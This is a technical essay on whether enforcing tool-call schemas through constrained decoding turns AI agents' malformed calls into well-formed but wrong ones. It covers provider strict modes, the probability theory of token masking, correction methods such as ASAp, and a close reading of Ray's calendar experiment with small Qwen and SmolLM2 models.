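# Whether enforcing valid tool calls turns AI agents' format errors into errors of meaning

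## How tool calls are written, checked, enforced and repaired

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the text the model writes. To book a meeting or search a database, the model writes a tool call, which is a machine-readable request to run a named function with given arguments. An ordinary program reads the request and runs the function. The program needs an exact format, so one missing bracket can stop the action. Developers can now force tool calls into the right format while the model is writing them, and the large AI companies offer this as a standard setting. It is less clear what happens to the calls that would otherwise have ended in a format error. They may now succeed, or they may have the right format but do the wrong thing.

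### One request, from prompt to calendar

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a small language model the request "Schedule a 30 minute meeting with Leo". The application sends the model this request and a description of the tools it may use. The model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model generates both the brackets that structure a tool call and values such as the meeting length in this way.

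Most tool calls use JSON, a notation for data in which names stand in quotation marks, a colon separates each name from its value, and braces hold the whole together. A correct call for Leo's meeting, with an invented title, topic, date and time, looks like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "create_calendar_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Meeting with Leo",
    "date": "2026-12-08",
    "start_time": "14:00",
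    "duration_minutes": 30,
    "attendee": "Leo",
    "topic": "budget"
  }
}
```

A parser first turns this text into data, and fails if the text is not JSON. A validator then compares the data with a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values that an output must have. Developers usually write schemas in a language called JSON Schema. Under Ray's schema, a call must contain all six arguments and no others, the date must be four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, and the duration must be a whole number of at least 1. If the call passes, the application runs the function. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, a developer guide with a very similar meeting example, explicitly makes the application responsible for this step. The application then sends the result back to the model, which writes an answer for the user or another tool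 call.

If the model leaves off the last brace, the parser stops and nothing reaches the calendar. If it writes `"duration_minutes": "30 minutes"`, the text parses, but the validator rejects the call because the value is a string and the schema requires a whole number. If it writes `"duration_minutes": 180`, both checks pass. This last case happened in Ray's experiment, where the model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but set the length to three hours, which any calendar would accept.

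The number 180 looks normal on its own, so the error can be found only by comparing it with the request. Ray could do this because the experiment included a small program that checked the tool name, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic against the expected values. A deployed application has no expected values to check against, because it relies on the model to work out the right arguments.

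### Four ways to get a valid call

The simplest way to get a valid tool call is to ask for one in the prompt. Ray's prompt names the tool and includes the instruction "Return only JSON". Developers can also rely on training. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, the company puts descriptions of the available functions in the model's instructions, using a syntax it has trained the model on. Both methods make a valid call more likely but don't guarantee one.

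Constrained decoding does rule it out, at least in principle, by blocking every token that would break a grammar or schema at each step of generation. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A component called a completion engine tests whether each token in the vocabulary could continue the text so far. It returns a token mask, a list with a one for each allowed token and a zero for each blocked token. The software then sets the probability of the blocked tokens to zero before picking the next token. In Leo's case, once the model has written `"duration_minutes":`, the mask blocks the quotation mark that would open the string "30 minutes". The digits 3 and 1 both stay available, so the grammar permits both 30 and 180.

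Post-hoc repair changes or regenerates a malformed output after the model has written it, for instance by adding a missing brace or by sending the error message back and asking for another attempt. It only works if something first flags the output as broken. Ray notes that retries triggered by the parser help with invalid JSON but do nothing for a valid call with wrong content.

These methods can be combined. A model trained on tool calls may receive formatting instructions, generate its output under a token mask, and still have that output checked and retried.

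### What the providers promise

Today's strict settings add constrained decoding to what the model has learned in training. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls the method grammar-constrained sampling. When a developer sets `strict: true` on a tool, Anthropic guarantees that the tool name is valid and the arguments match the schema, so a booking system expecting the number 2 does not receive the string "2". OpenAI recommends always turning on its own strict mode, which it builds on a feature called Structured Outputs. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) lists that feature among the systems with built-in grammar-constrained decoding. Structured Outputs replaced JSON mode, a weaker feature from 2023 that produced parseable JSON without holding it to a particular schema. OpenAI added the promise that output would match a schema a year later (*Introducing Structured Outputs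 in the API*, 2024). OpenAI advises developers still using JSON mode to validate the output and possibly retry.

Google promises that tool calls will follow the schema in two modes, `VALIDATED` and `ANY`, but not in `AUTO`, the default when a developer supplies only function declarations. In `VALIDATED` the model may write either a call or ordinary text, and in `ANY` it must write a call whatever the request.

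Many developers never change the defaults, so the defaults often determine whether schemas are enforced. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface leaves strict mode off unless the developer asks for it. The newer Responses interface tries to convert each schema into a form that strict mode supports. If it can't, it falls back to best effort, and the only sign is `strict: false` in the response. OpenAI also disables strict mode when a fine-tuned model, one that a customer has trained further, makes several calls in one turn. Developers must also turn on Anthropic's strict setting themselves, and it is limited to 20 strict tools per request. Two applications running the same model can therefore differ in whether their schemas are enforced.

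Even with enforcement on, some outputs may not match the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* both make exceptions for refusals on safety grounds and for outputs cut off at the length limit. Enforcement can itself contribute to these cutoffs. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison published remarks by a member of OpenAI's team, who called failures under enforcement "rarer but more catastrophic" because a confused model could keep producing technically valid output without ever closing the object.

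Anthropic also allows an exception for capitalization. Where a schema lists permitted strings, the output may differ from the listed value in its capital letters, and the response still completes normally with no error. Providers also differ in which rules they can enforce. Anthropic does not support numerical limits such as a minimum or maximum, so its interface would reject Ray's calendar schema as written, which requires a meeting to last at least one minute. OpenAI supports these limits, except for fine-tuned models. A maximum of 120 minutes would have blocked Leo's three-hour meeting but allowed a two-hour one.

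The providers do not promise that the content of a call is right. OpenAI says that "Structured Outputs can still contain mistakes", and warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can lead it to invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. Strict mode makes this problem worse because OpenAI requires developers to mark every field as required, and the model returns a value for each. The request about Leo, for example, mentions no date. Unless the developer has allowed an empty value, a model that makes the call must write some date, and any date in the right pattern will pass.

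### Two kinds of error, and whether anyone notices

The missing brace and the duration written as "30 minutes" are structural errors, in which a parser cannot read the output or the output breaks its schema. The three-hour meeting is a semantic error, an output that fits its schema but does the wrong thing. Choosing the wrong tool, making a needless call and failing to make a necessary one are also semantic errors.

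A failure is visible if some check in the running system detects it, and silent if it passes every check the system makes. Structural errors tend to be visible and semantic errors tend to be silent, but either kind can be visible or silent.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a meeting with Leo, and the model calls a deletion function with the wrong event number. The number is a well-formed string, so the call fits its schema and the error is semantic. Whether the error is visible depends on what is in the calendar. If no event has that number, the calendar returns "not found" to the model, and the agent can look up the right number and try again. If the number belongs to a dentist appointment, the calendar deletes the appointment and reports success.

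A value with the wrong capitalisation in an Anthropic tool call breaks the schema, so the error is structural. But Anthropic advertises strict tool use as removing the need to validate and retry calls, so an application built on that advice may have no validator to catch the mismatch.

Whether a failure is visible therefore depends on the system around the model as much as on the model's output. If an application shows the user "180 minutes with Leo, confirm?", Ray's silent failure becomes visible without any change to the model.

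### A larger share or a higher rate

Enforcement removes nearly all structural errors, so semantic errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures even if their number doesn't rise. Finding that almost every remaining failure is a well-formed but wrong call therefore doesn't show whether enforcement caused any of them.

We can answer this by measuring whether, and by how much, enforcement raises the wrong-but-valid rate on the same requests. This rate is the share of all outputs that fit the schema but are wrong. Ray measures it as the "wrong-valid-schema rate". The table gives invented figures for 1,000 requests, first without enforcement and then for four possible outcomes of switching it on.

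| | Correct | Wrong but valid | Structural errors | Semantic share of failures | Wrong-but-valid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 700 | 150 | 150 | 50% | 15% |
| All 150 structural errors become correct calls | 850 | 150 | 0 | 100% | 15% |
| 75 become correct, 75 become wrong | 775 | 225 | 0 | 100% | 22.5% |
| All 150 become wrong calls | 700 | 300 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| All 150 become wrong, and 100 correct calls turn wrong too | 600 | 400 | 0 | 100% | 40% |

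The semantic share jumps from 50% to 100% in every case, including the one where enforcement does nothing but good. Accuracy alone can mislead as well. When all 150 structural errors become wrong calls, the number of correct calls stays at 700, and a team that tracks only accuracy would see no change, although 150 failures that used to stop at the parser now reach the calendar. The bookkeeping is simple. Write *C*, *W* and *S* for the correct, wrong-but-valid and structurally broken outputs before enforcement, and *C′* and *W′* for the correct and wrong ones afterwards. If no structural errors remain, then

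*W′* − *W* = *S* − (*C′* − *C*).

Wrong-but-valid calls increase by the number of structural errors removed, minus the gain in correct calls. Experiments on real systems have produced different results. Ray found cases in which enforcement turned visible failures into valid but wrong calls. Maninger and colleagues tested enforcement on models writing code that calls web services. They found that it eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments and, on average, substantially raised the share of correct calls.

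Enforcement can slightly raise the rate of valid but wrong calls without doing any damage. Without enforcement, 150 of the 850 valid calls in the table are wrong, or 17.6%. If the 150 rescued calls were exactly as good as the rest, about 26 of them would be wrong, and the rate over all requests would rise from 15% to 17.6%. Those 26 requests would have failed without enforcement too, because the parser would have rejected the calls. Malformed calls probably come mostly from harder requests, so even a larger rise could occur without enforcement doing any damage.

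Totals cannot settle this, because different changes to individual calls can produce the same totals. For example, enforcement could produce 775 correct and 225 wrong calls by making half of the 150 structural errors correct and half wrong, as in the table. It would produce the same totals if all 150 became correct but 75 previously correct calls became wrong. In that case, enforcement would repair every structural error but also spoil some good calls, which a developer would want to know.

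Paired runs distinguish the two. The experimenter gives the same model the same requests with and without enforcement and records both outcomes for each request. This also removes the risk that one set of requests was easier than the other. Ray holds the problems fixed in this way. Lee and colleagues do the same for questions answered in free text and in a required format, and report a flip rate, the proportion of correct free-text answers that become incorrect under the format. They also apply McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose result changed to test whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would allow. In the second history above, the test would compare 150 changes for the better with 75 for the worse.

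Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a few answers would change even between two identical runs. An experimenter needs to repeat the run without enforcement to know how many. Turning on enforcement may also change more than the token mask. When a developer turns on structured outputs, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, so comparing results with the feature on and off tests the extra instructions and the mask together.

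## What blocking tokens does to the chances of right and wrong answers

Probability theory can separate the effect of the token mask from that of the extra instructions. If only the mask changes, and the grammar permits the correct call, masking cannot make either the correct call or a wrong but valid call less likely. The probability of malformed outputs shifts to these valid calls, and in bad cases all of it goes to wrong ones.

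### The masking rule

Suppose the model has just written `"duration_minutes":` in the call for Leo's meeting. For the next token, it gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.5, the digit 3 a probability of 0.3 and the digit 1 a probability of 0.2 (these numbers are invented). The mask blocks the quotation mark, so the remaining probabilities add up to 0.5. The software divides each by 0.5 to bring the total back to 1, which gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 1 a probability of 0.4.

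The divisor, usually written *Z*, is the allowed mass, the total probability the model gave to the tokens the grammar permits before the others were blocked. Because the software divides every permitted token's probability by the same *Z*, the digit 3 is still one and a half times as likely as the digit 1.

The probability of a whole output, *P*(*y*), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides each of these by the allowed mass at that step, so a valid output of *n* tokens ends with the probability

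*P*(*y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ),

and an invalid output ends with zero. Each *Z* depends on the tokens already written. Two valid outputs that begin differently can therefore have different divisors, and masking can change the odds between them.

### Why masking alone cannot lower accuracy

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) derive a guarantee from this formula. They compare the same model with and without a mask, and define accuracy as the probability of producing the correct answer.

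Their theorem needs four conditions. The prompt must be the same in both cases, and so must any reasoning the model wrote before its answer, which the theorem treats as fixed text. The grammar must permit the correct answer. At every step, at least one permitted token must have a probability above zero, since otherwise the software would have nothing to pick. An answer with the right content in a form that the grammar rejects is scored as wrong.

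Without the mask, accuracy is *P*(*y*) for the correct answer *y*. With the mask, accuracy is *P*(*y*) divided by a product of numbers that are each at most 1, so it is at least *P*(*y*). It is strictly larger if the mask removes any probability along the path to the correct answer. If several calls would be correct, the argument applies to each one and therefore to their total.

The theorem applies when tokens are picked at random, so accuracy is an average over many runs. Many systems, including the one in most of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If the greedy output is already valid without the mask, blocking other tokens doesn't change it, because each of its tokens is permitted and more probable than every alternative. The mask only affects outputs that would otherwise have broken the schema, and it changes them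 from the first forbidden token onwards.

For greedy decoding with an unchanged prompt, this rules out the earlier scenario in which enforcement also spoiled good calls. Every new wrong call must replace one that would have been malformed without enforcement.

### Wrong answers gain too

Masking divides the probability of every valid output by numbers no greater than 1, so the proof also shows that wrong valid calls cannot become less likely. The theorem guarantees that masking does not reduce accuracy, but it does not limit silent failures.

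Suppose a model must choose between two tools, and its first token is either "a" or "b". It picks "a" with probability 0.4, which always leads to the correct call. It picks "b" with probability 0.6, made up of a 0.1 chance of a wrong but valid call and a 0.5 chance of a malformed one.

Both first tokens are permitted, so the mask changes nothing at the first step. It also changes nothing after "a", where every continuation is valid, so the correct call keeps its probability of 0.4. After "b", five sixths of the probability is on text that breaks the schema. The mask blocks that text and scales the remaining sixth up to 1, which raises the probability of the wrong call from 0.1 to 0.1 ÷ (1/6) = 0.6.

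| | Correct | Wrong but valid | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Mask at each step | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Whole outputs rescaled | 80% | 20% | 0% |

If a parser catches every malformed call and nothing catches valid but wrong calls, masking cuts visible failures from 50% to zero and raises silent failures from 10% to 60%. Accuracy stays at 40%, which is consistent with the theorem. By the time the mask blocks a token, the model has already generated "b", and the software cannot undo it.

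The last row shows the result if the software instead removes whole malformed outputs and rescales the remaining probabilities. Valid outputs have a total probability of 0.5, so the correct call gets 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80% and the wrong one 20%. The correct call is still four times as likely as the wrong one, as it was without enforcement. A developer could get this result through rejection sampling, which means discarding each malformed call and rerunning the prompt until a valid one appears. This would take two attempts on average here, but far more where valid outputs are rare.

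Rescaling whole outputs does better in this example because malformed text mostly follows the wrong first choice. The reverse can also happen, for instance when the right tool has a complicated schema and the wrong one has a simple schema. If the labels are swapped, so that "a" always leads to a wrong valid call and "b" leads to either the correct call or a malformed one, masking at each step gives 60% correct calls and rescaling whole outputs gives only 20%. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on whether the model tends to break the format after bad choices or after good ones.

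### Methods that look ahead

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) treated the whole-output version as the proper target and named the task of reaching it grammar-aligned decoding. To reach that target one token at a time, the software must multiply each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from that token, would finish with a valid output. In the example, that chance is 1 after "a" and 1/6 after "b", which gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1, or 80% and 20% after rescaling. Ordinary masking in effect uses 1 for both, because each token can still lead to a valid output, however unlikely.

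Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem using Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it did so about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that permits only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that begin with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and after that the grammar allowed only 00000.

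The fall from 90% to 30% does not contradict the theorem, because one of the theorem's conditions is not met. The 90% includes correct strings of any length, most of which the grammar forbids. Under strict scoring, only a five-digit string starting and ending with 1 would have counted as correct, and masking cannot have made the model less likely to produce one.

Masking and whole-output rescaling agree only if, at every step, all the permitted tokens are equally likely to lead to a valid ending. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* and measure the gap for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid strings. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two methods give to any set of outputs, ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. In the example with "a" and "b" it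 is 0.4. The gap can therefore be large even for tiny JSON formats, but these results don't show whether the outputs were right.

Nie and colleagues could list every valid string for such small formats and remove the gap. They also prove that computing the exact correction is #P-hard for general grammars, so no efficient method is likely to exist, and practical methods have to estimate the correction.

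Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns from earlier attempts at the same prompt. The first attempt uses ordinary masking. ASAp then adds up the probability that the mask blocked and lowers its estimates for the tokens that led to those blocks. If the first attempt in the example began with "b", the estimate for "b" would drop from 1 to 1/6, and the next attempt would begin with "a" 80% of the time.

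ASAp eventually reaches the target but can be slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems in program writing and sentence parsing, using the model Mistral-7B. On one string-editing problem, ASAp returned a correct program 1,588 times and masking did so 12 times. On another, ASAp converged slowly and was correct 69 times, compared with 363 for masking. On some problems, its outputs had barely moved closer to the target after 2,000 samples. An agent that needs one tool call cannot wait that long. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the slowness to the number of possible errors, because ASAp has to encounter each one before it can adjust for it.

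Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, do this work before deployment. They draw 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar, record which ones parse, and train a very small model to predict from the parser's current position whether an output will be valid. The software then uses that prediction to adjust the probability of each permitted token. On average, their best versions came four to five times closer to the target than masking did. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. They tested the method on logical formulas and database queries, and measured closeness to the target and speed, but not accuracy.

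Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, build several outputs at once. They start with a batch of empty outputs, each with a weight of 1. At each step, they add a token chosen under the mask to each output, multiply the output's weight by the allowed mass, and then redraw the batch so that outputs with high weights are copied and those with low weights are dropped. Multiplying by the allowed mass exactly cancels the division that masking introduces. With ten outputs in the example, about four begin with "a" and keep a weight of 1, while about six begin with "b" and fall to 1/6. The total weights are about 4 and 1, which is again 80% to 20%.

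The weights brought modest gains in practice. With ten outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at writing database queries was 55.9% under masking alone and 59.7% once Loula and colleagues weighted the finished outputs. In a task where the model had to write a planner's goal in a formal language, the weights made no significant difference (8.6% against 8.3%). Checking the content helped much more than correcting the mask. Accuracy on that task reached 41.9% when the full method also ran the plan in a simulator and checked the result against the goal the model had written.

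In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on tool calls. Ordinary masking permits any token that could eventually lead to a valid ending, even if the output would hit its length limit first, as with the never-closed object that a member of OpenAI's team described. Dang and colleagues' first method blocks every token from which the model could no longer finish in time. Their second method also corrects for how likely the valid endings are, using a simpler statistical model that imitates the language model and is practical to compute with.

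On 1,000 requests with a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking with 16 parallel outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the JSON schema 95.4% of the time, and both new methods followed it every time. Accuracy was 69.7% with ordinary masking and 71.6% with the largest version of the second method. By subtraction, the share of valid but wrong calls rose from 25.7% to 28.4%. Less than half of the 4.6 percentage points of removed failures became correct calls, even though the second method is designed to correct the bias of masking. Generation with its largest version also took about ten times as long as with no enforcement, compared with 1.1 times as long for the method that only tracks the length limit.

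### Allowed mass as a measure of distortion

All these corrections depend on the allowed mass, which the software computes anyway when it applies a mask. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use it to measure how far masking shifts a model's probabilities. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a single masked step it equals log(1/*Z*), where *Z* is the allowed mass. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 bits if the model gave all its probability to permitted tokens, 1 bit if it gave them half, and about 6.6 bits if it gave them 1%. Reddy and colleagues add up the steps, average over the outputs that masking produces, and call the result the projection tax.

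The tax can be high even when masking has not changed the answer. Suppose every valid call must start with a brace, but the model is much more likely to start with a sentence and gives the brace a probability of 1%. Masking then divides the probability of every valid call by the same 0.01, so the odds between them stay the same. Masking shifts the odds when the tax differs between paths, as in the example, where it is zero after "a" and 2.6 bits after "b".

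The tax is also a poor predictor of whether the mask will change a single greedy output. A permitted token with a probability of 0.3 may still be the most likely token if the other 0.7 is spread thinly over many forbidden ones, and then the mask changes nothing. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the same derivation with this limitation.

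High allowed mass doesn't show that a call is right either. When a model gives nearly all its probability to digits after `"duration_minutes":`, the allowed mass is close to 1, whether the digits are 30 or 180. Low allowed mass can reveal a conflict between the model and the format, but there is no such conflict when the model is confident in a wrong value that fits the format.

Reddy and colleagues also suspect that forcing a model through formatting it would not have chosen may make it predict the content badly. In their toy example, the model must solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON object containing only the final answer. Under masking it answered 27, the value of 2*x* − 1, instead of 14. The allowed mass was close to zero for the first few tokens and stayed below 0.53 throughout.

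Rescaling whole outputs would hardly help here, because all the valid answers share the same opening and so the same early divisors. The model did better when it first wrote a draft without the mask and then generated the JSON under the mask with the draft in view. The draft made the JSON tokens more likely, and the probability of 14 rose to nearly 1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this procedure raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0%. But the draft also lets the model work out the answer, so the gain does not show how much damage came from low allowed mass.

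### When the guarantee does not apply

The theorem does not cover enforcement that also changes the prompt, as Anthropic's does by adding instructions. Changing the prompt changes the starting probabilities, so the correct answer may already be less likely before the software blocks any tokens. Lee and colleagues therefore vary the prompt separately from the decoder. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses in their experiments to differences in prompts and output formats.

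Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee requires the reasoning to stay fixed, and they accept that it does not hold when the schema covers the whole reply. A model that would have worked through a problem in ordinary text must then either answer at once or reason inside a JSON field, where it may reason differently. Accuracy falls to zero if the constraint excludes every line of reasoning that leads to the correct answer, and it is perfect if only such lines remain. Most constraints remove some reasoning that leads to right answers and some that leads to wrong ones, and the mathematics does not determine the overall effect.

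A grammar can also exclude the right answer, sometimes only because of its formatting. Models often wrap JSON in code fences, which many applications strip. If an evaluation accepts fenced JSON but the grammar forbids it, masking blocks outputs that would have counted as correct.

In other cases the grammar blocks the content itself. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes a TypeScript mask that supported only part of the language. When a model tried to call a function before defining it, which TypeScript allows, the mask blocked the name and forced the model to choose an existing function. The code was valid but called the wrong function. Across the experiments, such gaps made programs less likely to work.

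Tool schemas can have the same gap, as when a list of permitted values lacks the one the user needs. When no tool fits the request, the right response is to call none. Google's `ANY` mode rules that out, so every output the grammar permits is wrong.

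## The calendar experiment: valid calls with the wrong duration

In May 2026, Ray reported that enforcing a schema cut a small model's accuracy at writing calendar calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. Every call was valid with or without enforcement, so the mask should have changed almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues also proved that masking alone cannot lower a model's accuracy. The calendar test is part of a larger study, in which enforcement removed nearly all structural errors but did not increase the number of correct answers.

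### Where the malformed answers went

Ray studied models small enough to run on a phone or a laptop. The main run used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Hugging Face's SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion. Each of the three models answered 1,000 questions in five output modes, which gave 15,000 outputs, or 3,000 per mode. Three of the modes were free text. In the other two, the model wrote JSON, either following an instruction in the prompt ("prompted") or under a schema that the software enforced ("enforced").

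The last row of this table is a calculation, explained below.

| | Correct and usable | Wrong but valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 12.0% | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| Enforced | 11.0% | 88.9% | under 0.1% |
| Prompted, then perfectly repaired | 19.7% | 80.3% | 0% |

Enforcement cut the number of invalid outputs from about 1,150 to one. The share of correct and usable answers fell slightly, but the drop is within the statistical uncertainty. On balance, enforcement therefore replaced nearly all the failures that a parser would have caught with failures that it would miss.

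Ray's abstract gives a larger loss, from 19.7% to 11.0%. The 19.7% includes right answers in outputs that a program could not use because the JSON was malformed or broke the schema. These answers account for 7.7 percentage points, or a fifth of the invalid outputs. A repair step that fixed only the format could have made them usable and reached 19.7%, well above the 11.0% with enforcement.

Even that perfect repair would have raised the wrong-but-valid rate to 80.3%, because the other four fifths of the invalid outputs did not contain the right answer. Any method that makes every output valid would therefore have caused most of the rise. The rate under enforcement was 88.9%, only 8.6 points higher than with a perfect repair.

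### Five kinds of question

A program generated the questions and their correct answers from templates. This let Ray mark the outputs automatically, but the questions are much narrower than what real users ask. Each model received 200 questions of each of five kinds: counting the balls left in a box after someone adds some and removes others, giving the last letters of a list of words, naming the person who holds a key after two swaps, deciding whether a short logical formula is true, and writing out a complete calendar call as the answer.

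| Question | Prompted: valid | Prompted: right answer, usable or not | Prompted: right and usable | Enforced: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 33.0% | 32.2% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Last letters | 79.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Who holds the key | 98.7% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 16.5% |
| True or false | 33.3% | 36.8% | 27.2% | 33.3% |
| Calendar call as answer | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In arithmetic, the models found the right number about a third of the time with prompting alone, but nine tenths of those right answers were in unusable objects. Enforcement made every object usable, but only 5.3% contained the right number. A team that counted only usable answers would see accuracy rise from 3.3% to 5.3% and miss that repairing the unusable objects well could have raised it to 32.2%.

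The malformed arithmetic outputs were also right more often than the valid ones, 43% of the time against 10%. A malformed output therefore doesn't always mean that the model couldn't solve the problem. The models may have broken the format by writing out their working, which helped them get the answer right. The enforced schema would have prevented them from doing this.

On the true-or-false questions, usable answers rose from 27.2% to 33.3% with enforcement, though a coin flip would have scored 50%. The letter and calendar questions were too hard for these models in either mode, so their results are almost no use for measuring accuracy. They still add to the rise in wrong-but-valid outputs, because enforcement turned malformed wrong answers into valid wrong answers.

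### One model gained and three lost

The averages of 12.0% and 11.0% are close, but individual models moved in opposite directions. The table also includes a separate check that Ray ran on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For the three smaller models, the prompted figures are derived from the enforced accuracies and the changes that Ray reports.

| Model | Right and usable, prompted | Right and usable, enforced | Change in wrong-but-valid rate |
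|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.8% | 2.7% | +51.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3% | 11.7% | +29.2 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2.9% | 18.7% | +37.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.0% | 23.7% | +31.6 points |

SmolLM2 improved because it rarely produced usable JSON from a prompt alone. Ray's main measure, the "constraint tax", doesn't show the size of this gain. It is baseline accuracy minus accuracy under the constraint, and Ray sets it to zero whenever the constraint helps. Even for SmolLM2, though, the wrong-but-valid rate rose by more than twice as much as the rate of correct answers.

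The gain may also depend on the software used to run the models. Ray did the enforced runs on vLLM, then repeated them on a similar program called SGLang. The two smaller Qwen models scored about the same on both, but SmolLM2's accuracy changed. SGLang also needed a patch to one of the model's internal calculations before it would work on Ray's hardware.

Ray included the 3B model to see whether the loss would disappear in a somewhat larger model, and it did not. Across the three Qwen models, the loss grew with size in percentage points but shrank as a share of each model's performance when prompted, from 69% to 52% to 39%. Three models from one family are too few to extrapolate from, and Ray makes no claim about larger ones.

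### Two hundred meetings

Ray ran the calendar test only on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the same 200 requests in each mode. The prompt template states the meeting's length, attendee, topic, date and start time. The model had to copy these into the right fields and make up a title, which the checker ignored. Ray quotes only one sentence of the request behind Leo's three-hour meeting, but the full request must also have given the date, time and topic, because the model got them right.

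| | Correct | Only the duration wrong | Only the topic wrong | Several fields wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 183 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Enforced | 96 | 102 | 0 | 2 |

All 400 calls were valid, so tracking validity would not have revealed any of the errors. At least 87 requests that produced a correct call under prompting produced a wrong one under enforcement. All 104 failures under enforcement had a wrong duration, and the duration was the only error in 102 of them. The model handled topics better under enforcement.

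Ray attributes the losses in the study to the limited capacity of small models. A small model may need to write down partial results, and a strict schema uses its capacity for field names and punctuation instead. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic but fits the calendar test badly, because copying "30" from the request into a field requires no partial results, and the model was also told to return only JSON in the prompted mode.

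### Why the mask alone cannot explain it

A mask can move only the probability that the model would have given to invalid outputs. In the calendar test, the model produced no invalid outputs in 200 prompted attempts, so that probability was very likely below 2%. Moving so little probability cannot cause a loss of 43.5 points. Random variation between runs cannot explain the loss either, since the 95% confidence interval for the loss is 36 to 51 points.

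The main run has the same problem. When prompted, the models wrote valid answers to 98.7% of the questions about the key, so a mask could only have raised accuracy, by at most 1.3 points. But accuracy fell by 12.5 points. All three Qwen models also gave fewer usable answers overall, which the theorem rules out if the prompt stays the same and the grammar permits every answer that the scoring accepts.

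*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a later experiment on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. The Llama and Mistral models tested already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points, as the mathematics predicts.

Other software has produced losses that a perfect mask could not. In *STAGE* (2026), adding a grammar to a model trained to turn text into JSON lowered the accuracy of the values it filled in by two points and the share of outputs that matched their schemas by four points. A grammar that accurately represents a schema should not make outputs less valid, unless they hit a length limit. So the grammars that real software builds can differ from the schemas developers write, or can affect generation in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

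### What else may have differed

Something besides the removal of invalid outputs must have changed between Ray's two calendar modes. Ray gives no sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens), software versions or link to the code, so several causes remain possible.

The prompt template that Ray prints doesn't list the fields. To produce a valid call from it, a model would have to guess the exact names `duration_minutes` and `start_time`, put them inside an object called `arguments`, and add an unrequested title. A model of this size is unlikely to do that 200 times out of 200, so the prompted runs probably used a fuller prompt, perhaps with the schema or an example in it.

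If the prompt in the enforced runs did not describe the schema, those runs differed from the others in prompt as well as decoder. vLLM's documentation advises developers to describe the schema in the prompt even when the software enforces it, because this can improve results notably. However, a missing description would not easily explain why the model got every date and attendee right but half the durations wrong.

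The order of the fields could explain that better. The request mentions the duration first, and a model without a mask might write it first too. In Ray's schema, the duration comes after the title, the date and the start time. A validator accepts the fields in any order, but a mask may not. XGrammar, one of the libraries that vLLM uses to build masks, has a setting that allows any order, but it is off by default. A mask that enforces the schema's order would block some calls that the validator counts as valid, and the theorem would no longer apply to those calls. The model would also have to write the duration just after a clock time, which might make it more likely to get the duration wrong.

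These two explanations do not fit together well, because a model with the schema in its prompt would probably follow the schema's order even without a mask.

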